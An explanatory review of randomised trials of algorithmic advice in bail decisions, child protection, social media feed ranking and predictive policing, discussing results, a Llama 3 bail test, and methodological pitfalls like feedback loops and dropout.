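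The full analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues has the same pattern. The software alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge, while the difference in mistaken releases was generally not statistically significant. For new offences, the evidence favours the judge if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. Below that ratio, the evidence is inconclusive. The researchers tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured the software.

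The paper's claim that the software is less accurate than the judge therefore depends partly on how much weight unnecessary bail gets. In the 2024 version of the paper, the results favoured the judge if unnecessary bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, but only 0.35 times as bad as a violent offence. Someone who thought a violent offence twice as bad as unnecessary bail would still prefer the judge.

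The comparison also tests the local formula as much as the risk scores. The formula recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25%. A more lenient cutoff on the same scores would have produced fewer unnecessary bail orders. The New York study compared its algorithm with judges at equal release rates, so its more favourable result does not contradict this one.

The same method can evaluate a system that was not part of the trial. The researchers used it on Llama 3, an open large language model that Meta released in April 2024. They told the model to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the information that goes into the PSA, and asked for a 0 or a 1 followed by an explanation. Llama 3 was also much harsher than the human judge and would have imposed far more unnecessary bail. Its rate of mistaken releases did not differ significantly from the judge's.

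This does not show how current models would do. Llama 3 is more than two years old, and the prompt required an answer before an explanation. The prompt also did not include the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said in court. Since the trial data are public, researchers could run a newer model on the same cases without another trial, though the bounds would be wide if the model often recommended release where the judge had set bail.

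### How the comparison can go wrong

The cancellation works only if the advice affects defendants' behaviour through the bail decision and in no other way. A defendant who hears that a computer has rated him dangerous might behave differently, so he must not learn whether the judge saw the advice.

Other release conditions are probably a bigger problem. A Dane County judge can also order drug testing, monitoring or no contact with a particular person, and Ben-Michael and colleagues leave these orders out of their analysis. Suppose that in the invented trial, the advice had no effect on bail but led the judge to order more monitoring, which prevented 20 arrests. Twenty more people would then be released without a new arrest, and the subtraction would wrongly give 20 fewer unnecessary bail orders.

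The advice in one case must also not affect decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that this holds when the same judge sees advice in only half of her cases. She might ignore it so that she treats everyone consistently, or learn patterns from it and apply them to the cases without advice. She might also stop trusting the software after seeing it make mistakes. Any of these could make the trial a poor guide to what would happen if the court used the advice in every case.

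Analysing only first arrests prevents a defendant's earlier case from affecting the result, but a judge can still learn from other people's cases. Raji and Liu point to two-stage trials in economics, which also vary how many people in each cluster receive the treatment. A court could show some judges the advice in most of their cases and others in only a few. That would need many judges, but the Dane County trial had only one, whose habits may be unusual.

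The remaining assumption, that the outcome without bail is the right standard, is a value judgement, and arrest is itself a disputed measure of crime. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that the outcome without bail is too narrow a standard. They add a group to the safe, preventable and risky defendants described earlier, made up of people for whom bail backfires because police would arrest them only if the judge set it. This could happen if, for example, raising the money left someone in financial trouble. The Dane County analysis treats bail for such a person as no worse than bail for someone who would not be arrested either way.

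The proposed alternative, a triage score, takes account of what would happen under each decision. A court could then count bail as more valuable when it prevents a crime and more harmful when it causes one. However, this again requires assuming that the records contain every relevant reason for the judge's decision.

### A second trial, in Utah

That assumption is more plausible in Utah, where the same research group ran another trial of the PSA. Judges there made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files. The trial covered 9,855 cases in four counties. The court randomised by defendant, so a person who was arrested again stayed in the same group.

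The software was harsher than the judge in Dane County but much more lenient than the judges in Utah. In 52.7% of all Utah cases without the advice, the judge set cash bail when the software would have recommended release. With the advice, this share fell to 46.1%.

The tables that Imai and colleagues provide for Utah allow a rough version of the same subtraction. Out of every 100 defendants, judges released about 18 without the advice and 24 with it. With the advice, the number released and then arrested within two years rose from about 2.2 to 3.0, and the number released without a new arrest rose from about 16.1 to 20.6. The advice therefore prevented about 4.5 unnecessary bail orders per 100 cases and led to about 0.8 more mistaken releases.

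If the two mistakes count equally, wrong decisions fell by 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. The advice did harm if a mistaken release is more than about five times as bad as unnecessary bail. This calculation has the same weakness as the one for Dane County, because the Utah advice also covered monitoring.

The difference between the two places makes sense. Most people the Utah judges released were not arrested again, so persuading harsh judges to release more people would usually prevent more mistakes than it caused. The same score may do little to improve the decisions of a judge who is already more lenient than the software.

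### Experiments outside the courtroom

Laboratory experiments are cheaper than randomised trials in courts and can include many more decision-makers. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses, 531 laypeople read profiles of real offenders and predicted whether police would arrest them again within three years. Some participants saw an algorithm's prediction at the start. Others made their own prediction first, then saw the algorithm's and could revise theirs, so the researchers could see when the advice changed someone's mind. A randomised trial in a court can't show this, because the judge makes only one decision in each case.

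Advice usually has modest effects in such experiments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did considerably worse than the algorithm alone. In Dane County, by contrast, the software alone did worse than the judge.

Laboratory tasks differ from a judge's, however. Participants generally get a short, tidy profile, while a judge may also have police reports and lawyers' arguments, some useful and some distracting. Participants only have to predict an arrest, whereas a judge must decide what risk would justify bail. Researchers also choose past cases with known outcomes, which avoids missing data but leaves out people whose outcomes nobody recorded.

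*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a trial in child protection, comes closer to the court studies. It took place in a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm scored each child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years on a scale of 1 to 20. The researchers randomised by household whether the team could see the score, and 4,681 children took part between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible.

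Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the scores. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The evidence has limitations. The researchers chose the six measures in advance but not how to combine them, and several of the individual measures reached statistical significance only among children referred in the trial's first year.

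Hospitals record a child's injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family, so Grimon and Mills could compare outcomes for all the children directly, without the cancelling argument. Those outcomes show whether children fared better, but not whether any particular decision was right.

The teams did not investigate more families overall, nor did they just investigate the children with the highest scores. The algorithm summarised a family's history but did not use the new allegation, which the workers could see. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score helped them interpret the allegation in light of that history, and the gains came mostly from the more complicated cases. Dane County's judge also had information that the software lacked, so extra information alone can't explain why the advice helped in Colorado but had no detectable effect in Dane County. The Colorado workers decided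 in groups, which may have made a difference.

In Colorado, researchers randomised by household, so a child stayed in the same group if someone reported the family again. In a similar trial elsewhere, researchers randomised by team and day, so families who came back could switch groups. But in Colorado the same workers discussed some families with scores and others without. If they applied what they had learned from the scores to the other families, the trial would have underestimated the benefit of the scores.

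## Randomised trials of social media feeds

Social media companies run randomised trials far more often than courts do. In an A/B test, a platform randomly assigns users to one of two versions of its feed, then compares how the two groups behave. Its software logs clicks and viewing time, so little of this data is missing. However, the company chooses which versions to test and what to measure. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites internal tests at Twitter in which people spent more time on the site when an algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replies and reposts, than when the newest posts came first. The extra time doesn't show whether users valued what they saw, or whether it changed their politics.

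Platforms can test broader questions if they choose to. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Facebook experiment on 61 million people that tested whether certain messages affected voter turnout. But *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes most platform tests as undisclosed, impossible to reproduce and often commercially driven.

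Off-policy evaluation can estimate clicks from logs, and test accounts can record what a feed shows, but neither can measure how a feed affects people's opinions. To measure that, a researcher has to change the feeds of randomly chosen people and survey them afterwards. She can ask the platform to make the change, pay users to switch a setting, or have them install a browser extension that reorders the posts they see. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that platforms rarely cooperate.

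### Meta's 2020 election studies

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cooperated with academics during the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say on the analysis and received no payment, and Meta could not block publication. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner, the professor who assessed the collaboration. He called the studies rigorous but said Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

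In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed for three months. These volunteers spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. The researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, views on issues or affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party).

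In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the algorithm but ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. Among the 23,377 participants, posts from like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Posts from sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap, and posts from the other side increased only modestly. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. A later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, reports a similar null result from removing political adverts for six weeks.

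The value of a null result depends on which effects it rules out. The three-month trial by Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but it could have missed smaller ones. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and an effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the distribution to about the 55th percentile.

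Another problem is that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the study. These "break-glass" measures were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues did not report the changes. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around the time of the changes.

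Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the entire 24% fall and applied throughout the trial, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been only about 22% lower than the chronological feed's (0.591/0.76 ≈ 0.78). This calculation is rough because the two papers define untrustworthy content differently and the fall began in November, almost halfway through the trial.

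Guess and colleagues acknowledged that their results might differ with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues reply that the system changed during the trial itself, and that a company could deliberately improve its feed while researchers were studying it. Random assignment still made the comparison between the two groups fair, but for part of the trial the comparison group saw an emergency feed that Meta later withdrew. The criticism is weaker for the trial of like-minded sources, since both of its groups used the algorithmic feed and presumably had the same emergency changes.

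### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could therefore run a trial without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study.

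About three-quarters of the participants had been using the default algorithmic feed, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The researchers could therefore separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Each figure below compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Change, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
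|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the effects in the first column and none in the second are statistically significant. A small sample can't explain the lack of effects from switching the algorithm off, because 3,759 people started on the algorithmic feed and 1,206 on the chronological feed. Neither switch affected people's party allegiance or affective polarisation.

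To find out why, the researchers compared the posts in the two feeds. The algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. It also contained about 20% more conservative posts but only 3% more liberal ones. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

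The findings from X and Meta could be consistent if Facebook's algorithm had already influenced whom people followed. Guess and colleagues moved people from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one, so they measured only the effect of switching the algorithm off. People would have kept seeing the accounts it had led them to follow. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on attitudes on X either. People who leave Facebook entirely stop seeing those accounts, and Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment.

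The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm, perhaps because they want more control over what they see. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not change the results, but the researchers did not measure such personality traits. The evidence on followed accounts is also limited, since only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names. None of these trials tested what happens when Facebook users switch the algorithm on for the first time.

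The political direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. The trial took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X can change its algorithm at any time. The effects also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

### Reordering posts in the browser

With a browser extension, researchers can test their own ranking without the platform's agreement, whereas a platform's feed settings let them compare only the feeds it already offers. When a participant opens the site, the extension intercepts the incoming posts and sends them to the researchers' server, which returns them in a new order.

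*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports two parallel experiments that used this method on X during the 2024 election campaign. A large language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted extra ones taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people took part in total.

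After a week of altered feeds, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. But the effects went in opposite directions, as we would expect if hostile posts affect people's feelings. Most participants (74%) did not notice any impact on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

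The choice of posts may explain why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on polarisation and Nyhan and colleagues did not. Nyhan's team demoted everything from like-minded sources, including family news and holiday photographs, and only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw was political. Piccardi's team targeted hostile political posts and recruited only people with enough politics in their feeds for the change to matter. Hostile posts made up about 11% of these people's feeds before the experiment.

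*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Its organisers, Stray, Baker and colleagues, held a competition for new ranking methods, took three of the entries and added two methods of their own. A browser extension applied the five rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, each assigned to one of the rankings or to a control group with the platforms' usual feeds.

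| Ranking | What it did | Fall in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | 0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
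| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | 0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. This is consistent with the Meta results, because an effect of 0.027 is much too small for the trial of like-minded sources to have ruled out.

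The effects on engagement were also small. Compared with the control group, participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. At least on X, a ranking designed to reduce hostility did not reduce the time users spent there, although people often assume that a platform's own ranking already maximises that time.

The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on only three: polarisation, time on the platforms and users' experiences. They found no significant effects on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

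### Which outcome makes a feed good?

A trial can show that one feed produces more of some outcome than another, but someone still has to decide what a feed should achieve. Platforms usually make engagement the goal, on the theory that people's clicks reveal what they want. Milli and colleagues tested this theory by asking users. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

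Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). The tweets the algorithm selected were angrier and more hostile towards the other side, and they worsened readers' opinions of their political opponents. An A/B test that measured only time spent would have favoured the algorithm without detecting users' dissatisfaction with its political tweets.

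Ranking by stated preference can filter out opposing views. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted, it contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithmic feed, mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared, along with attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. But the problem may persist even then, because people may sincerely want a feed that confirms their views.

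People may also welcome each video as it appears but regret the lost evening the next day. Milli and colleagues could not detect such a change of mind because they asked about each tweet during a single survey. Stray and colleagues came closer to measuring it by asking people to recall good and bad experiences on social media over the previous two weeks. Their index of positive experiences fell by 0.038 standard deviations across the five rankings. It fell most with Add News (0.068), which also had the largest estimated effect on polarisation. Whether Add News improved the feed therefore depends on how much a small reduction in hostility is worth to someone who enjoys the site slightly less.

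Civic outcomes are also open to dispute. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, polarisation fell partly because people felt cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. Stray and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether affective polarisation leads to political violence or weakens support for democratic norms. The trial on X is even harder to judge because whether a shift towards conservative opinions is good is a political question. People of any political view could object that users never chose to have a company's ranking influence their opinions, though a chronological feed also influences them by showing more from the accounts that post most often.

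### Dropout, phones and short trials

Feed trials depend on people keeping the software installed and answering surveys, whereas trials of court advice can follow defendants through official records. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the browser extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The early departures do not bias the comparison between rankings, because the researchers left everyone's feed unchanged for at least the first 14 days. But they do limit the results to people willing to keep a research tool in their browser.

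Later departures are more worrying, because an unpleasant feed may drive people away. If the people who left were those it had made angrier, the remaining participants would look calmer than the whole group. An effect this small could arise if 3% of the treatment group left after their hostility had risen by one standard deviation, while the control group lost the same number of typical participants. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences in dropout between the groups, which is reassuring, but similar numbers of people can leave for different reasons.

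In the trial on X, 22.7% of people who had to change their setting dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who did not have to. Gauthier and colleagues used Lee bounds to test how much this difference could matter. They trimmed the group that kept more people until the dropout rates matched, once by removing its highest scores and once by removing its lowest, which gave a range for the effect. They concluded that dropout did not drive their results.

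Browser extensions also miss most phone use. Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in a desktop browser. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, but these participants could still see the ordinary feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the measured effect. If half of someone's browsing was on a phone, and the effect is proportional to exposure, changing the feed on both devices would have doubled the effect. It is less clear whether the results apply to people who use only a phone, since none could take part.

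The length of a trial matters because people adjust. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared in a survey the day after the experiment. They still felt warmer towards the other party in that survey, but the researchers did not measure this again. Stray and colleagues argue that their trial was long enough to capture the lasting effect of a new ranking, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust. Even six months may be too short to show effects on friendships or party loyalty that build up over years.

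### When everyone's feed changes

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) emphasises that social media users create and distribute content as well as consume it. A trial that changes a few thousand feeds leaves almost everything that other people post unchanged. In the Meta study, participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends with algorithmic feeds, and those feeds could influence what the friends shared.

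None of these trials could measure how people would change what they post if a platform adopted the new ranking for everyone. Suppose a politician gets a million views for an angry post and 100,000 for a polite one. She won't notice if 5,000 trial participants stop seeing her angry posts. If everyone's feed changes, angry posts may no longer get more views and she may change her tone, which would also affect people who read her posts elsewhere. Stray and colleagues expect such changes to make their rankings more effective, and they cite evidence that less polarised users go on to share less polarising content. But politicians and influencers might instead learn to phrase attacks so that the software scores them as compassionate, which would shrink the benefit seen in the trial.

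One solution is to change the feed for whole communities or countries and compare them with others, much like the two-stage trials that Raji and Liu suggest for courts. But communities overlap and there are few countries to compare, so the estimates would be noisy. Only the company could run such a trial on a closed platform.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues see an opportunity in open platforms such as Bluesky, which let outsiders build and run their own feeds and moderation services. Researchers could offer a new ranking to an entire community and observe how its members' posts change, on phones as well as computers. But Bluesky's users sought out an alternative to the large platforms, so they may not respond to a new feed as Facebook's users would.

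## Predictive policing and crime that is never recorded

Police forces use recommendation systems to decide where to patrol and whom to watch. The best-known system for places is PredPol, an American product called Geolitica since 2021. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and lists those where crime is most likely during the next shift. Other systems score people. In 2013, Chicago's police piloted a list of people they considered at highest risk of gun violence (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016, *Predictions Put Into Practice*). *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes a 22-year-old man on the list who had no record of violence. A police commander came to his home and warned him not to commit any further crimes.

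Both kinds of forecast are hard to check because police never learn of many crimes. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites an American survey in which victims had reported 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Scores for people are even harder to check, because a burglary report shows where the crime happened but often not who did it. Once police act on a forecast, they can change both how much crime occurs and how much they record.

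### Two ways a patrol changes the record

Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes in a month, and residents report 30 in each. The software sends extra patrols to the first district, where officers uncover 20 crimes that nobody had reported. The police now have 50 crimes on record there and 30 in the other district. The software seems to have picked the right district, although both had the same number of crimes.

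Patrols can also make a good forecast look bad. Suppose the first district would have had 100 crimes and the second 80, but patrols deter 30 in the first, leaving 70. If residents report 30% of crimes in both districts, police receive 21 reports from the first and 24 from the second, so the software seems to have picked the wrong district. If officers also uncover 20 unreported crimes in the first district, police record 41 crimes there and 24 in the second, a gap of 17 instead of the 6 they would have recorded without patrols. An evaluator can't tell from these totals alone how many crimes the patrols prevented and how many they uncovered.

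Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found signs of both effects in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added burglary to the crimes that determined the daytime boxes, which changed the list officers received. The software kept producing the old list in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers had been told to patrol with similar boxes they no longer saw.

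Including a box on the list given to officers reduced serious property and violent crime there by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 9.3. Calls about gunfire rose by more than 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 0.49, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or residents called more readily with police nearby. Recorded traffic incidents seem to have risen too, though that evidence is weaker. The jurisdiction did not record where police cars went, so these figures measure the effect of giving officers the list, whether or not they followed it.

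### How forecasts can feed on themselves

Police add new records to the data behind the next forecasts, so a distortion can grow. PredPol's published model estimates the crime rate in box n at time t as

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)), summed over earlier crimes in the box.

The first term is the box's usual crime rate. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the rate, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. The formula treats a crime that a patrol uncovered the same as one that a resident reported.

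Lum and Isaac ran this algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated actual drug use by applying a national health survey to a simulated population that matched the city's residents. Drug use appeared to be fairly even across the city, but two largely poor and non-white areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white ones. Lum and Isaac then assumed police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the data. Over the simulated year, the forecasts for targeted areas exceeded those for other areas by a growing margin. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows that a feedback loop can arise but not how strong it is in a real city.

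Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). One officer covers two districts, and the urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each in district B. Every morning he draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If he finds a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour.

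If crime is equal in the two districts, the share of days the officer spends in each settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start. He never learns that the districts have equal crime. If he finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, he eventually goes to B almost every day. If his patrols were proportional to crime, he would still go to A 48% of the time.

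The researchers propose leaving some of the crimes that officers discover out of the data. If police spend 90% of their days in district A and 10% in district B, 90% of their discoveries in A and 10% of those in B should be left out. Two districts with equal crime then contribute equally to the data (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). As in inverse propensity weighting, a discovery counts for less where police were more likely to be looking. This method requires records of who discovered each crime and how likely a patrol was in each place. It does not account for deterrence, which the model leaves out.

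### Crimes that residents report

PredPol defended its tool by saying it used neither arrests nor drug offences. The company told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it avoided drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Most crime reports come from the public, with victims and witnesses supplying about 80% and police on the scene about 6%, according to figures cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Akpinar and colleagues also mention a randomised trial in Pittsburgh where 20,000 patrols of crime hot spots led to only four arrests, which would add very little to a feedback loop based on arrest records.

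The urn model supports part of this defence. Suppose residents' reports track crime accurately and count as much as officers' discoveries. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the model sends the officer to B 53.6% of the time, compared with a fair share of 52.4%. With rates of 10% and 20%, he goes to B 73% of the time instead of 67%. The feedback loop still sends him to B too often, but the distortion no longer keeps growing.

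But residents' reports may not track crime accurately. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the Oakland data already included reports that led to no arrest, and that people in some neighbourhoods report more crime than people in others. (HRDAG is the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation.)

Akpinar and colleagues tested how much differences in crime reporting could matter, using simulated crimes in Bogotá. They took reporting rates from a survey of about 10,000 residents, in which the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% between districts. A model like PredPol's then chose 50 hot spots a day, each a square kilometre. In Usaquén, where victims reported least, it predicted only 20% of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, it predicted 126% of the true number. These errors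 came from the reports themselves rather than from a feedback loop, since the simulation included no patrols.

Dividing the forecasts by each district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the true number, but the model still often chose the wrong squares within a district. Police also can't assume that poor or minority areas report less. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes how to find areas whose reporting patterns differ from those of similar areas, but warns that the difference is not an estimate of the missing crime.

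### Compared with what?

Even without the software, police would still choose where to concentrate their patrols, often using the same records, so a biased forecast may be no worse than the alternative. PredPol's founders made this argument after studying arrests in Los Angeles. According to The Markup (2021), they found the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the patrol areas.

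*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were densest. The researchers replayed 300 days of Baltimore's crime records, starting in January 2019. Each simulated officer had a 50% chance of noticing a crime in his neighbourhood. Only crimes that officers noticed or residents reported went into the next day's forecast. The researchers ran eight versions, varying the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents reported 40% of crimes or none.

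PredPol led officers to the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight versions. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to Black and white neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more unevenly spread over time in all eight versions, while patrols guided by a map of the past month's crime did so in six, and those guided by a map based on a longer history did so in three. The direction of the racial bias depended on the data, with patrols mostly drifting towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults and towards white ones when it used all crimes.

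The Oakland result therefore does not carry over to every city, and the simpler maps had feedback loops too. The simulation is less useful for judging which neighbourhoods in Baltimore have too many police, because it treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, assumes that everyone is equally likely to report them, and leaves out deterrence.

### Trials on the street

A field trial can measure deterrence because officers patrol the predicted locations. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of the algorithm behind PredPol in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The algorithm and a human analyst each chose 20 boxes, 150 metres square, usually for a 12-hour shift. To measure accuracy without the effect of patrols, the researchers counted crimes in boxes not given to officers. In Kent, officers received neither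 set, so the trial there tested only accuracy.

| Share of targeted crimes that fell in the chosen boxes | Algorithm | Analyst | Map of the past 7 days | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Southwest division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

The algorithm beat the analysts in all three places. In Kent, though, anyone with a map of the past week's crimes could have achieved much of its advantage over random boxes.

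In three Los Angeles divisions, the researchers also randomly chose whether officers received the algorithm's map or the analyst's on each of 510 days. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know they came from two sources. On days with the algorithm's map, crime was 7.4% lower for every 1,000 minutes of patrol, according to CrimeSolutions, which summarises evaluations of crime programmes. On days with the analyst's map, the estimated effect was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

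That result is hard to interpret because the trial randomised the map but not the time officers spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they were free, which is more likely on quiet days, so low crime may have led to more patrolling as well as more patrolling leading to low crime. A simpler comparison is the number of targeted crimes per day under each map. Based on the trial's counts, Foothill had 5.6 under both maps, while North Hollywood had 8.7 under the algorithm's map and 8.9 under the analyst's. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. This comparison leaves out the third division, whose counts omit some shifts. Several of the study's authors also had a financial stake in PredPol, as the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* points out.

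Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, ran a trial of a model that the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, had built. Every month the model used past crimes, juvenile arrests and other records to identify small areas at high risk of property crime, and the police concentrated special patrols there. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the experimental districts than in the control districts. Possible reasons include low statistical power and poor implementation, so the trial does not show that the forecasts were useless.

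The trial that Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* tested what police should do with forecasts. Software called HunchLab chose three boxes per district for an eight-hour shift each day. The researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups of five:

- officers heard about the boxes at the start of their shift
- officers heard about them, and a marked police car patrolled only those boxes
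- officers heard about them, and an unmarked car did the same
- officers had no access to the software.

The trial covered property crime for three months in 2015, then violent crime for another three. Where marked cars patrolled, property crime was 31% lower than expected in the boxes and the blocks around them. The other groups showed no meaningful reduction, and in some of them violent crime was higher than expected. Even the 31% reduction would not show that the software worked, because the control districts had neither the forecasts nor a car assigned to risky blocks. Sending a car to the blocks with the most crime last month might have worked as well.

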